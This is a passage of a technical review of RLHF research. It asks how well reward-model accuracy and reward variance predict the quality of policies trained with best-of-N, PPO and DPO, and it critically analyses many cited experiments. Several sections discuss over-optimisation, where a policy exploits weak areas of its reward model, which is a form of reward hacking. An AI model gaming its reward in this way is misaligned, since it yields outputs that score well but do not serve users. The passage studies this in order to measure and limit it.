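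Accuracy also predicted the outcome of PPO less well when GPT-4o had paraphrased more of the test prompts. Matching the subject of the test pairs to that of the prompts helped for best-of-N, where accuracy on mathematics pairs had a correlation of 0.61 with results on mathematics prompts, but after PPO that correlation was only 0.15. Accuracy on safety pairs predicted chat quality after PPO better than accuracy on chat pairs did (0.61 against 0.35), perhaps because PPO trains on all subjects at once and training on one affects the others.

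Using five responses per prompt instead of two raised the correlation for PPO only from 0.64 to 0.67, an increase smaller than the variation between samples of test responses. Calibration is how well the size of a score difference reflects the chance of being right. In these experiments, calibration error had a correlation of only 0.06 with policy quality after PPO, although *Reward Models are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (2025) suggests that neglected calibration problems may be one reason why benchmark scores and training results diverge.

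### Why equal accuracy can hide different policies

Wen and colleagues also asked how much over-optimisation a given accuracy should lead one to expect. They started from the simplest form of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure becomes less reliable once people optimise for it. Suppose the proxy reward is the true reward plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed with variances s² and n². Among responses with a proxy reward of c above average, the true reward is then on average only d · c above average, where

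d = s² / ( s² + n² )

So d is the share of the measured improvement that is real. Wen and colleagues computed its relation to accuracy numerically, but it also has a simple exact form. For two random responses, the difference in true reward and the difference in proxy reward are both normal, with a correlation of √d. Two such variables have the same sign with probability ½ + arcsin(√d)/π, and this probability is the accuracy. Solving for d gives

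d = sin²( π · (accuracy − ½) )

| Accuracy | Share of the measured improvement that is real |
|---|---|
| 60% | 10% |
| 70% | 35% |
| 80% | 65% |
| 90% | 90% |

If this model were right, accuracy would be enough to predict the quality of the trained policy. The true reward would also keep rising as long as the proxy reward did, but more slowly.

The experiments fit this in some cases but not others. When the ground truth was the reward model trained on unflipped labels, the true reward hardly fell as N increased in best-of-N selection. When it was the model trained with 15% of labels flipped, the true reward eventually dropped for nearly every proxy, including proxies about as accurate as those in the first case. The likely problem is the assumption that the noise is independent. A reward model that overrates one particular kind of response may make few errors on a test set, but optimisation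 will favour those responses.

### A peak in small models

Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024) go further in *The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF*, claiming that moderately accurate reward models produce better policies than highly accurate ones. They used PPO to train T5 language models of three sizes to write long answers to factual questions. Each reward model was a small network based on Longformer, a 2020 model for long documents, and scored relevance, factuality or completeness. Stopping the reward models' training at different points gave accuracies of 49–69% for relevance, 64–77% for factuality and 44–70% for completeness. On all three tasks, the best policy came from a reward model in the middle of the accuracy range.

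This is weak evidence for a general rule. The most accurate reward model was wrong on almost a quarter of its test cases, so we can't draw conclusions from the experiment about reward models with 90% accuracy. The policies were evaluated by other reward models, whose accuracies of 70%, 78% and 71% were barely higher than those of the best models in the test. Because these evaluators err so often, the highest point on a plot of many runs can easily fall in the middle by chance.

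Chen, Zhu and colleagues propose that moderate accuracy makes training more stable and prevents overfitting, but their measurements show no consistent pattern across tasks. With T5-small, the best reward model for relevance gave higher and more variable rewards than the most accurate one. The best one for factuality gave higher and less variable rewards, and the best one for completeness gave lower and more variable rewards. The policy's KL divergence was lower than with the most accurate reward model for relevance, and higher for factuality and completeness.

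### A plateau in larger ones

There is better evidence that policy quality levels off as reward models improve than that it peaks and then falls. In *It Takes Two*, Lu, Shen and colleagues (2024) ran PPO on every combination of ten starting policies and ten reward models, all built from Llama 2 7B. They varied quality through the amount of training data, from none to 10,000 examples for the policies and from none to 100,000 pairs for the reward models. GPT-4 then rated the trained policies' answers to 1,000 StackExchange questions. Better reward models and better starting policies generally improved the results up to a point, after which further improvements in either brought no gain.

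To find out why, Lu and colleagues had two of the starting policies answer 1,000 prompts and asked people to choose the better answer to each. Their best reward model matched these choices on 60.5% of the pairs. Larger models did not help, and the figure with Llama 2 70B was 60.4%.

The 7B reward model was only 66.1% accurate on ordinary test pairs, so the disagreement of about 40% on the policies' own answers means its accuracy fell by about six points. (The headings for the policy and reward model scores in the paper's comparison of sizes appear to be swapped.) Some of the remaining disagreement may reflect differences between annotators. The drop is compatible with the finding that a policy's own responses make no better test pairs, since all reward models could lose accuracy on them and keep the same order.

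The reward model's errors did affect training, since PPO produced a better policy when Lu and colleagues removed the prompts on which the reward model and people disagreed. An automatic version of this filter, which dropped the 20% of prompts with the worst estimated mismatch, improved results by up to 4.5%, while dropping 20% at random made no significant difference. However, each PPO run had only 200 steps with batches of 32, and such short training may limit how much a better reward model can help.

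### Benchmarks checked against real training

Two groups built benchmarks for reward models and checked them against policies trained with those models. In *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) introduced Preference Proxy Evaluations, which contains 16,038 human votes from Chatbot Arena and a set of responses that programs can check for correctness. They used nine popular reward models with high *RewardBench* scores to score the same 128,000 responses from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. For each reward model, they then trained a copy of Llama with DPO on the resulting pairs. Chatbot Arena users compared the policies without knowing which was which and cast 12,190 votes.

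| Reward model | Accuracy on checkable answers | Arena score of the policy |
|---|---|---|
| Athene 70B | 69% | 1216 |
| Athene 8B | 62% | 1209 |
| InternLM2 7B | 60% | 1204 |
| OffsetBias 8B | 64% | 1200 |
| ArmoRM 8B | 61% | 1189 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct without further training | | 1178 |
| Skywork Llama 3.1 8B | 61% | 1176 |
| Skywork Gemma 2 27B | 56% | 1173 |
| InternLM2 20B | 63% | 1173 |
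| Nemotron 4 340B | 61% | 1172 |

Four of the nine reward models, including the largest, failed to improve the policy. But the differences between the policies are modest. The best scored 44 Elo points above the worst, which on the usual scale means it would win about 56% of the time, and each score is uncertain by about ten points either way.

Accuracy on the human votes was the best predictor of these scores, and Frick and colleagues put the benchmark's correlation with them at 0.77. A reward model's accuracy in its weakest categories predicted the scores slightly better than its average accuracy did, with a correlation of up to 0.80. Frick and colleagues suggest that a policy can exploit any area in which its reward model is weak. *RewardBench* scores correlated negatively with the results.

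With nine data points, a 95% interval around the correlation of 0.77 runs from roughly 0.2 to 0.95. Frick and colleagues also compared many measures and subjects, and the highest of many correlations tends to be lower in a new sample. The human votes also had an advantage because most of the training prompts came from the same pool of Arena conversations, and Arena users judged the policies. Matching prompts predicted training results better in the simulated experiments too. The study is valuable because real people judged the policies, but the reward models only labelled pairs for offline DPO, so the results may not carry over to reinforcement learning.

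#### RewardBench 2

Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) tested both best-of-N and PPO in *RewardBench 2*. Their benchmark has 1,865 prompts in six areas, including factuality, mathematics and safety. For most prompts, the reward model must pick the one correct response out of four, so chance is 25%. They first had 113 reward models choose among 16 responses from Tulu 3 8B SFT, a fine-tuned model that had not yet had preference training. The benchmark score correlated at 0.87 with the average result on seven tasks.

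They then ran PPO with 17 reward models, starting from the same Tulu model. That model averaged 54.1 on nine tasks before PPO, and the version trained with DPO on similar data averaged 60.3.

| Reward models | Number | *RewardBench 2* | Best of 16 | After PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Built from Tulu, suitable training data | 9 | 49.8–68.7 | 48.0–53.8 | 59.5–60.7 |
| Built from Tulu, poor scores | 3 | 6.1–42.0 | 20.8–49.8 | 38.0–56.4 |
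| Built from Tulu, trained on other prompts | 2 | 65.6–66.7 | 49.2–50.0 | 57.0–58.5 |
| Built from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 3 | 69.4–72.9 | 54.7–56.4 | 54.5–56.4 |

In the first group, the reward models' benchmark scores differ by 19 points, but the scores of the policies trained with them differ by hardly more than one. The best policy came from the reward model with the second-lowest benchmark score in that group. Lu and colleagues found the same kind of plateau with older models and with GPT-4's ratings instead of benchmark tasks, so it is unlikely to result from using one particular judge or from simulated preferences.

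These results also show how much a correlation depends on the sample. The correlation between *RewardBench 2* and the result of PPO, calculated from the published scores of all 17 reward models, is 0.72. It falls to 0.21 without the worst reward model and to −0.72 without the three poor ones. A developer could therefore use the benchmark to rule out reward models that are too bad to use, but in this sample it would have led to the wrong choice among the rest. Frick and colleagues selected only strong reward models, which may help explain their negative correlation for the first *RewardBench*.

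Accuracy predicted best-of-N results better than PPO results here, as it did for Wen and colleagues, so the difference between the two methods does not depend on a simulated ground truth either. Later work tries to predict reinforcement learning results better by weighting each ranking error by the harm it does in training, but *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) reports that the correlation can still be weak.

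### Reward models from a different lineage

The three reward models built from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct had the highest benchmark scores of the 17 and were the best at choosing among Tulu's responses. But PPO with them improved Tulu by only 0.4 to 2.3 points, compared with 5.4 to 6.6 for the first group. A weaker KL penalty did not close the gap. Malik and colleagues conclude that the reward model should come from the same lineage as the policy, and advise developers to apply a high-scoring reward model's training recipe to their own model instead of using that reward model directly.

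Tulu 3 and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct count as different lineages here, although both derive from the same pretrained Llama model and differ only in their later training. That difference was enough to spoil the result. Malik and colleagues did not run PPO across model families, because PPO is complicated when the reward model and the policy divide text into different tokens, so the effect of a larger difference is unknown.

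The cause is also unknown. These reward models were good at choosing among the responses Tulu wrote before PPO, so the poor results probably arise as the policy changes. Malik and colleagues found that reward models slightly favour text from the model they are built on. This bias might push a policy in an unhelpful direction, but they did not test whether it explains the results.

A shared lineage mattered less when the reward model only labelled pairs for DPO. In the Arena experiment, the reward model built from InternLM2 7B improved Llama by 26 points, while Skywork's, built from Llama 3.1 8B, did not improve it. The advice to match lineages therefore applies to PPO, where the reward model keeps scoring new text as the policy moves away from its starting point.

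*R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives a more recent example of similarly accurate reward models producing very different policies. It compared two generative reward models, which write out a justification before they choose a response. Qwen3 14B and RRM 32B scored within 0.6 points of each other on three benchmarks, including *RewardBench 2* (87.9% and 88.5%). *R-Align* then used each to train a Qwen3 8B policy with reinforcement learning under the same settings. The reward rose steadily in both runs, but the policy trained with Qwen3 14B kept improving, while the one trained with RRM 32B collapsed.

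Lai and colleagues attribute the collapse to bad reasons for correct choices. Gemini 3 Pro checked the reward models' justifications against reference explanations on *RewardBench 2*. It judged the justification unsound for 37% of RRM 32B's correct choices, compared with 20% of Qwen3 14B's. In one type of unsound justification, the reward model praised bullet points when the real difference was empathy. A policy trained with such a reward model could learn to add bullet points without empathy. But Qwen3 14B also belongs to the same model family as the policy, and there was only one run for each reward model, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of reasoning quality from that of lineage.

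## Which properties of a reward model help a policy learn

Accuracy depends only on the order of a reward model's scores. Reinforcement learning also uses the size of the differences between them, and it applies the scores to responses that the policy writes. Reward models with the same accuracy can therefore train very different policies. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) attribute part of the difference to how far apart the scores are. Shang and colleagues attribute another part to which responses the reward model misjudges.

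### Reward variance

PPO and its relatives are policy gradient methods. They make sampled responses more likely if they score above the policy's current average and less likely if they score below it. In the simplest case, the softmax function acts on one adjustable number per response, its logit. A small training step then changes a response's logit in proportion to

π(y | x) · ( r(x, y) − average reward )

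If all the likely responses have almost the same reward, the policy hardly changes, even when the tiny differences are in the right order. Reward variance measures how far apart the rewards are:

reward variance = the average of ( r(x, y) − average reward )² over the policy's responses to a prompt

In the table, two reward models put four responses in the same, correct order.

| | Probability under the policy | Reward model A | Reward model B |
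|---|---|---|---|
| Good response | 30% | 1 | 1 |
| Fair response | 40% | 0 | 0.99 |
| Poor response | 30% | −0.9 | 0.98 |
| Gibberish | Almost 0 | −1 | −1 |
| Reward variance | | 0.54 | 0.00006 |
| Change in the good response's logit | | +0.29 | +0.003 |

Reward models A and B are both 100% accurate, and both use the full range from −1 to 1. But nearly all of B's range separates gibberish from everything else, and this policy never writes gibberish. As a result, the good response gains probability about 100 times faster under A.

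Razin and colleagues prove that this kind of slow start lasts. The time needed to raise the average reward by a given amount is at least a constant divided by the cube root of the initial reward variance, averaged over the training prompts. Cutting the variance to a thousandth therefore raises the minimum time tenfold. Low variance makes the gradient small, and the proof shows that the higher derivatives are small too, so the gradient cannot grow quickly. The bound holds for both the ground truth reward and the reward used in training, however accurate the reward model is.

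The theorem only establishes when learning must be slow. High reward variance does not guarantee fast learning, and even a reward model that scores responses at random can have high variance. As a partial converse, *MMR1* (2025) proves that the expected improvement under REINFORCE, the simplest policy gradient method, is at least proportional to a prompt's reward variance. However, that improvement is in the training reward, which may differ from the true reward.

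Best-of-N sampling doesn't depend on variance. A perfectly accurate reward model always picks the best of the N candidates, even if it scores that candidate only slightly higher than the others, so no other reward model can do better. This fits the earlier finding that accuracy predicts best-of-N results better than PPO results, which Malik and colleagues also observed with benchmarks other than their own. Their reward models from another lineage chose well among Tulu's responses but trained Tulu poorly. One conjecture is that this happened because they scored the responses in the right order but close together.

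### Testing the effect of variance

For their main experiment, Razin and colleagues trained five reward models for a Pythia 2.8B policy, each on a different mix of pairs from the policy itself and from UltraFeedback. ArmoRM, a publicly available reward model, served as the ground truth and labelled all the pairs. The researchers made a sixth reward model by multiplying ArmoRM's rewards by 0.001 on half of the prompts, which lowers the variance without changing any ranking. They then trained the policy on each reward with RLOO, a policy gradient method that needs less computation than PPO.

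Each reward model's rewards were divided by their standard deviation over responses to 500 prompts to put the models on the same scale. The reward variance is then roughly the share of a model's total variance that comes from differences between responses to the same prompt. The rest comes from differences between prompts, which don't help the policy choose a response.

| Reward used in training | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's responses | Accuracy on UltraFeedback |
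|---|---|---|---|
| All pairs from the policy | 0.63 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| 75% from the policy | 0.62 | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| 50% from the policy | 0.56 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| 25% from the policy | 0.44 | 61.6% | 75.4% |
| No pairs from the policy | 0.31 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| ArmoRM with reduced variance | 0.11 | 100% | 100% |
| ArmoRM (ground truth) | 0.26 | 100% | 100% |

Training on the altered ArmoRM raised the true reward much more slowly than training on less accurate reward models, which is unsurprising because the altered ArmoRM gave almost no signal on half of the prompts. A more informative result is that, in the first couple of epochs, training on one of the learned reward models raised the unaltered ArmoRM's score faster than training on the unaltered ArmoRM itself.

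This advantage did not last. With longer training on the learned reward models, the true reward levelled off sooner and could fall, as expected from over-optimisation. Policies trained on accurate reward models also usually reached a given true reward at a lower KL divergence from the starting policy. Variance therefore matters most in short runs, with accuracy becoming more important as training continues.

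Razin and colleagues repeated the experiment four times with a smaller policy, and in three of the repeats they also changed one other element. The table gives Pearson correlations across the six reward models after one epoch. The last column uses the average of variance and accuracy on both kinds of pairs.

| Experiment | Variance and training reward | Variance and true reward | Variance plus accuracy, and true reward |
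|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 2.8B | 0.98 | 0.83 | 0.94 |
| Pythia 1B | 0.94 | 0.41 | 0.89 |
| Pythia 1B, rewards scaled differently | 0.94 | 0.28 | 0.81 |
| Pythia 1B, another ground truth | 0.89 | 0.39 | 0.73 |
| Pythia 1B, fine-tuned on the reward models' data | 0.66 | 0.26 | 0.29 |

Variance predicts well how fast the training reward rises, but it correlated strongly with true reward only in the first experiment. The combined measure did better in most of the repeats. In the last repeat, the five learned reward models had nearly the same variance, so variance could not explain much. With only six data points, one of them the artificially altered ArmoRM, these correlations illustrate the theorem but do not show how much variance matters among ordinary reward models.

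Training a policy for longer can also reverse a comparison between reward models. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) trained policies with two versions of a 4B reward model that reasons before it judges, only one of which had extra training as a judge. The policy trained with that version peaked at an Elo rating of 803 but had dropped to 501 by step 460, when the other policy was at 542.

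### Raising the variance

Multiplying all rewards by 10 multiplies their variance by 100, but it doesn't help the policy learn. In practice, training estimates the gradient from a few sampled responses, and scaling up the rewards magnifies the noise in that estimate along with the signal. In preliminary experiments, Razin and colleagues found that scaling did not change their results. They suggest training reward models to leave larger margins between responses instead.

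*Accelerating RLHF Training with Reward Variance Increase* (Yang, Gu and colleagues, 2025) adjusts the rewards of each group of responses to the same prompt to maximise their variance, while keeping the average reward, the allowed range and the order. Suppose four equally likely responses have rewards of 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. The adjusted rewards are 1, 1, 0 and 0, and the variance rises from 0.05 to 0.25. In general, at most one reward level remains between the two extremes. The order of two responses never reverses, but some that had different rewards now tie, so the method loses some information about order in exchange for higher variance.

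The researchers report that the adjustment makes training with GRPO, another policy gradient method, significantly more efficient. Standard GRPO already divides each group's rewards by their standard deviation, which cancels any uniform scaling, so higher variance alone could not explain a gain. The gain would have to come from the new pattern of rewards, in which all rewards in the upper half are equal.

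### The best reward model depends on the policy

Reward variance depends on both the reward model and the policy. Suppose two reward models each give a high reward to a different excellent response and the same low reward to all others. A policy that often writes the first model's high-reward response and almost never the second's will learn quickly from the first model and hardly at all from the second. The reverse is true for a policy that often writes the second response and almost never the first. Razin and colleagues prove this even for policies that start with the same average true reward, so the difference does not come from one policy being better.

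They also trained several policies with four public reward models. The table gives the rise in true reward for three of the policies, averaged over three runs, in units of its standard deviation.

| Policy | GRM Gemma 2 2B | GRM Llama 3.2 3B | Tulu 2 8B | RM Gemma 2B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B, fine-tuned | 0.176 | 0.148 | 0.173 | 0.108 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, fine-tuned | 0.280 | 0.278 | 0.320 | 0.274 |
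| Llama 3.2 1B Instruct | 0.105 | 0.124 | 0.097 | 0.101 |

The Tulu reward model was the best for the fine-tuned Llama and the worst for the instruction-tuned version of the same model. RM Gemma 2B had the highest variance with every policy and raised the training reward most, but it was the least accurate and never the best by true reward. GRM Llama was the best for each of three policies with about 3 billion parameters, though its lead on one was too small to mean much. When trained with GRPO, the fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B did about equally well with all four reward models. The best reward model can therefore depend on the policy, but in these experiments most were usable with every policy.

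### Harmful, benign and beneficial errors

Variance does not distinguish between a reward model's errors, but Shang and colleagues classify them by their effect on how fast the true reward rises.

| Response that the reward model misjudges | Reward it receives | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| A bad response | More than the best response | Harmful: the policy learns to write it |
| A bad response, likelier than the best one | Above the policy's average, below the best response | Harmful: the policy can stall on it |
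| Any response except the best | Below the policy's initial average | Usually benign: it does not gain probability |
| A response the policy almost never writes | Any | Benign: it barely affects training |
| A mediocre response, likelier than the best one | Low | Can be beneficial: the policy avoids stalling on it |

The update rule for logits explains most of these effects. A response gains only if its reward is above the average, and its gain is proportional to its current probability. (The proof for unlikely responses has a limit: the longer training lasts, the rarer the response has to be, and the required probability shrinks exponentially with training time.)

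#### How a mediocre response stalls training

One of their examples has five possible responses. The best has a true reward of 1, a mediocre one has 0.8, and three bad ones have −1. The policy starts with a 50% probability on the mediocre response and, in the hardest version, only 5% on the best. The table compares the first training step under the true rewards with the first step under a faulty reward model that also gives the mediocre response a reward of −1.

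| | Initial probability | Change in logit, true rewards | Change in logit, faulty rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best | 5% | +0.05 | +0.095 |
| Mediocre | 50% | +0.40 | −0.05 |
| Each bad response | 15% | −0.15 | −0.015 |

Under the true rewards, the mediocre response's logit grows eight times as fast as the best one's, because the policy generates it ten times as often. The best response therefore loses probability at first, despite having the highest reward. As the policy concentrates on the mediocre response, the average reward approaches 0.8 and the updates shrink towards zero. The best response's probability falls to a few hundredths of one per cent before it recovers, according to a rough calculation from the same rule. It then takes hundreds of times as long to dominate as it does under the faulty rewards, which raise its probability from the first step.

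The faulty reward model fails to rank the mediocre response above the bad ones, so it gets three of the ten pairs wrong, an accuracy of 70%. Its initial reward variance is also lower, 0.19 compared with 0.82 for the true rewards. The true rewards are therefore better on both measures, yet the policy learns more slowly from them. Learning stalls because the variance collapses during training, which the initial variance doesn't show. Once the policy writes the mediocre response 99.9% of the time and the best one otherwise, the variance under the true rewards is 0.00004.

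#### From the example to language models

Shang and colleagues prove that the delay can be arbitrarily long if the best response is rare enough at the start. The proof covers a single prompt, exact gradients and a linear softmax policy, in which each response has fixed features and training adjusts only their weights. The main theorem also assumes that no two responses share features, so learning one doesn't directly help or hinder another.

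That last assumption matters most for language models, where a mediocre answer and an excellent one often have much in common. If their features are similar, moving towards the mediocre response need not stall progress towards the best one. If they are extremely similar, the policy may even need the reward for the mediocre response to reach the best one. If the features point in opposing directions, the delay gets worse. The assumption of exact gradients seems to matter less, since the stall also appeared when the researchers repeated the example with sampled responses. But a policy that learns from samples can't learn from an excellent response it never samples.

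An experiment with a real language model suggests that such stalls occur. Shang and colleagues trained Qwen3 1.7B with GRPO to satisfy two constraints at once, such as starting the response with a verb. One reward gave half a point for each constraint, and the other gave a point only for satisfying both. When one constraint was much easier at the start, the policy could end up learning only that one under partial credit, but could learn both under the all-or-nothing reward. However, it learned both in only about half of the all-or-nothing runs and learned neither in the rest. With other constraints, the policy learned both under partial credit even though one started out much easier. So giving mediocre responses a low reward is risky when fully correct ones are rare.

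### Harm-aware accuracy

Plain accuracy counts every wrongly ranked pair as an equal mistake. Shang and colleagues propose harm-aware accuracy, which overlooks a mistake if the rejected response scores below the policy's average. A pair counts as correct when

r(x, y_l) < the larger of r(x, y_w) and the average reward of the policy's own responses to x

Suppose the average score, estimated from ten sampled responses, is 0.5 and the chosen response scores 0.1. A rejected response that scores 0.3 is wrongly ranked above the chosen one, but it is below the average, so training will still make it less likely and the pair passes. If the rejected response scored 0.7, training would make it more likely and the pair would fail. The rule can be too lenient because it also passes pairs where the chosen response is excellent and training makes that response less likely too.

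To test the measure, the researchers trained four language models with 13 reward models each, using RLOO on UltraFeedback prompts. They treated ArmoRM's scores as the true reward and checked how well each kind of accuracy predicted the rise in that reward. The rank correlations in the table are calculated from their published results and rounded to one decimal place.

| Policy | Plain accuracy | Harm-aware accuracy |
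|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B Instruct | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Llama 3.2 1B Instruct | −0.1 | 0.4 |
| OLMo 2 1B SFT | −0.2 | −0.2 |
| Qwen3 1.7B Base | 0.3 | 0.3 |

Harm-aware accuracy clearly helped on the two Llama models and made almost no difference on the others. On Qwen, the two measures were nearly identical for every reward model, so hardly any mistakes were forgiven. Shang and colleagues report that all the correlations were below 0.4, and with 13 reward models even a correlation of that size could be due to chance. Both measures predicted much less when computed on *RewardBench 2* instead of the training prompts.

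They also tried giving less weight to pairs of responses that the policy was unlikely to write. This did not consistently help, so errors on unlikely responses are probably not the main reason accuracy predicts so poorly. A simpler reason is that many of the reward models worked about equally well. On Qwen, 12 of the 13 raised the true reward by 2.0 to 2.3, so there was little difference to predict.

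The choice of simulated ground truth also affects which reward model appears best. With ArmoRM as the ground truth for Llama 3.2 1B, all the Skywork reward models did worse than four others. When a Skywork model was the ground truth, the other five Skywork models took the top five places. A reward model may therefore seem to train policies well partly because it is similar to the model used as the ground truth. Harm-aware accuracy also did better than plain accuracy when measured by win rates from a GPT judge, so that result does not depend entirely on using a reward model as the ground truth.

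The largest failure in the experiment came from an InternLM2 reward model with 1.8 billion parameters, and the choice of judge cannot explain it. The model's plain accuracy was 82.8% for all four policies, because that measure does not depend on the policy.

| Policy | Harm-aware accuracy | Rise in true reward | Win rate against the starting model |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 1B SFT | 85.4% | +0.28 | 62.8% |
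| Llama 3.2 3B Instruct | 89.2% | +0.22 | 70.4% |
| Qwen3 1.7B Base | 83.2% | −0.97 | 19.1% |
| Llama 3.2 1B Instruct | 85.0% | −1.95 | 0.9% |

This reward model was the best of the 13 for OLMo by true reward, but after training with it, the smaller Llama lost to its own starting version in 99% of comparisons. The harm-aware accuracies for the two policies differ by less than half a point.

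## Whether a low ranking accuracy means the objective was missed

Ranking accuracy measures the trained policy itself rather than the reward model behind it, so it is tempting to treat a low figure as proof that training failed. The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Preference training aims to make chosen responses likelier than rejected ones.
2. Ranking accuracy measures how often a policy achieves this.
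3. Ranking accuracy is low, below 60% on many datasets.
4. Training has therefore missed its aim.

### What training aims at

Neither RLHF nor DPO directly requires the model to give the chosen response a higher probability than the rejected one. If the chosen response is much less likely than the rejected one under the reference model, it can remain less likely even at the RLHF optimum.

Chen and colleagues nonetheless describe DPO as directly optimising ranking accuracy. The result they cite covers only pairs that the reference model already ranks correctly. If the loss on such a pair is 0.6 or less, the chosen response has become more likely relative to the rejected one since training began, so it still ranks higher. This proves that DPO preserves correct rankings when the loss is low, but not that it corrects wrong ones.

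The argument is stronger if we compare the policy's ranking accuracy with the optimum's instead of with 100%. Chen and colleagues calculated idealised accuracies of mostly 97–99%. If these are right, a poor reference model doesn't excuse the low scores.

Figures from Yang and colleagues lead to a very different estimate of idealised ranking accuracy. They examined Llama 3 8B Instruct on preference pairs labelled by the reward model ArmoRM. With β = 0.1, they found that the RLHF optimum would rank 45.5% of the pairs wrongly, which gives an idealised accuracy of only 54.5%. By that standard, a score of 55% is no evidence that a model missed the objective.

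The low estimate is no more reliable than the high ones. The average reward lead was 0.02 (0.20 nats after dividing by β). Under the Bradley-Terry model, raters would prefer the chosen response only 50.5% of the time with a lead that small, which is hardly plausible when each pair consists of a model's best-scored and worst-scored responses. The leads are probably differences between raw ArmoRM scores, which are not on the Bradley-Terry scale.

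Yang and colleagues also report that the reference model's gaps have a standard deviation of about 47 nats. If the gaps are normally distributed, we can calculate the idealised accuracy for more plausible levels of agreement among raters.

| Raters who prefer the chosen response | Idealised accuracy, β = 0.1 | Idealised accuracy, β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 50.5% | 54.5% | 56% |
| 60% | 58% | 84% |
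| 75% | 63% | 99% |
| 90% | 72% | Almost 100% |

If raters agree moderately, a perfectly trained policy would have a ranking accuracy only slightly higher than that of real models at β = 0.1, but much higher at β = 0.01. A low ranking accuracy is therefore good evidence of a missed optimum only if β was small or the raters agreed strongly.

The change in accuracy during training is more informative than the final accuracy. On these assumptions, accuracy before training would be about 54%, and with 75% agreement and β = 0.1, meeting the objective would raise it by nine points. DPO changed the summed accuracy of Zephyr and Tulu by less than one point. If their data were similar, both models fell short of the objective, but by much less than the 57-point gap that Chen and colleagues calculated for each model's summed accuracy.

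### What the likelihoods of two fixed texts measure

Chen and colleagues consider ranking accuracy more important in practice than implicit reward accuracy, because models generate text from the policy's probabilities rather than from a ratio of two models' probabilities. But the ranking of two texts matters only if the policy might write one of them. In the worked example near the start, even after training, the policy would write the chosen response only about once in 10⁵⁵ attempts. Ranking it above the rejected response would change nothing users see unless similar responses also became more likely.

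The likelihood of a response also depends on how many ways there are to word the answer. Suppose the right answer to a question has 1,000 equally likely wordings and the wrong answer has only one. A policy that answers correctly 90% of the time gives each right wording a probability of 0.09% and the wrong answer 10%. Every pair of a right and a wrong response is then misranked, because the wrong response is 111 times as likely. Averaging over tokens doesn't change the ranking if all the responses have the same length.

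The implicit reward ranks the responses correctly in this case. Suppose the reference model used the same wordings but was right only half the time. Training has then raised the probability of each right wording from 0.05% to 0.09% and lowered that of the wrong answer from 50% to 10%, so the right answer has the higher implicit reward in every pair. The reference term that lets DPO leave pairs in the wrong order can also remove differences in likelihood that have nothing to do with quality.

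### The claim that DPO and RLHF are only conditionally equivalent

Yang and colleagues, whose paper appeared at ICML 2026, trace the wrong rankings to a hidden assumption in DPO's derivation. In their account, DPO optimises the same objective as RLHF only if the RLHF optimum ranks every pair in the dataset correctly. For each pair, this requires

gap under the reference model > −( r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l) ) / β

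The main text presents this as a condition for putting the optimal policy into the Bradley-Terry model. If the condition fails, the loss can fall during training while the model still ranks the rejected response above the preferred one.

This claim is partly withdrawn in the appendix, which states that the substitution is valid whatever the sign of the optimal policy's gap, and that RLHF would also leave the rejected response ahead on such a pair. The remaining claim is about where the two methods stop, since RLHF has a finite optimal gap while DPO's loss keeps falling as the gap grows.

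That difference is real, but it comes from the labels and not from the reference model. Suppose 73% of raters prefer the chosen response, which corresponds to a reward lead of 1, and let s be the growth of the gap since training began. If the data contain both kinds of vote in their true proportions, the average DPO loss is

−0.73 · log σ(βs) − 0.27 · log σ(−βs)

This loss is lowest when σ(βs) = 0.73, which gives s = 10 for β = 0.1, whatever the reference model's gap was. If the data contain only the majority's choice, the loss is −log σ(βs) and has no minimum at any finite s.

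| Gap under the reference model | RLHF optimum | DPO with both kinds of vote | DPO with the majority label only |
|---|---|---|---|
| −64 (the condition fails) | −54 | −54 | No finite optimum |
| +5 (the condition holds) | +15 | +15 | No finite optimum |

The proof by Yang and colleagues switches between these two kinds of data. It uses the true preference rates to show that the methods agree when the condition holds, but only the majority label to show that they differ when it fails. With the same kind of data throughout, the condition does not affect whether the methods agree. There appears to be no published reply to the theorem.

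In *Energy-Based Preference Model Offers Better Offline Alignment than the Bradley-Terry Preference Model*, Hong, Zhang and colleagues raise a separate objection to the equivalence. They argue that the DPO loss can have several minimisers, only one of which has an implicit reward that matches the true reward up to a constant. This objection does not depend on whether the optimum ranks pairs correctly.

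### Constrained preference optimisation

Even if the theorem does not hold up, a developer may want a policy that ranks the training pairs correctly, and Yang and colleagues propose a method for this. Constrained preference optimisation shares its initials with contrastive preference optimisation, the CPO in the earlier comparison of methods without a reference model, but the two are unrelated. The constrained method adds γ times the policy's average log-probability gap on the dataset to the RLHF objective. An approximation then gives the loss for one pair:

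−log σ( reward margin − γ · ( 1/π_ref(y_w | x) + 1/π_ref(y_l | x) ) )

The added term is a target margin, which is larger when the reference model assigns the responses low probability. Yang and colleagues prove that the optimal policy ranks every training pair correctly if γ is large enough.

The formula, taken literally, produces extremely large targets. The chosen response in the worked example had a log-probability of −132 under the reference model, so with γ = 0.25, the value used in the main experiments, the target is about 5 × 10⁵⁶. With targets this large, every pair would have a gradient weight of 1, and changing γ would have no effect. But when Yang and colleagues raised γ from 0.10 to 0.25, the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 26.5% to 34.0%. They may have used probabilities on another scale, such as averages per token, in which case the proof does not directly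 cover the trained models.

In the main comparison on Llama 3 8B Instruct, the constrained method had a length-controlled win rate of 26.6%, against 25.1% for DPO and 25.9% for SimPO. On Arena-Hard it scored 32.6%, against 28.9% for DPO and 30.0% for SimPO. These leads are small, and the baselines look weak, since Meng and colleagues reported length-controlled win rates of 48.2% for DPO and 53.7% for SimPO when they trained the same model on ArmoRM's labels.

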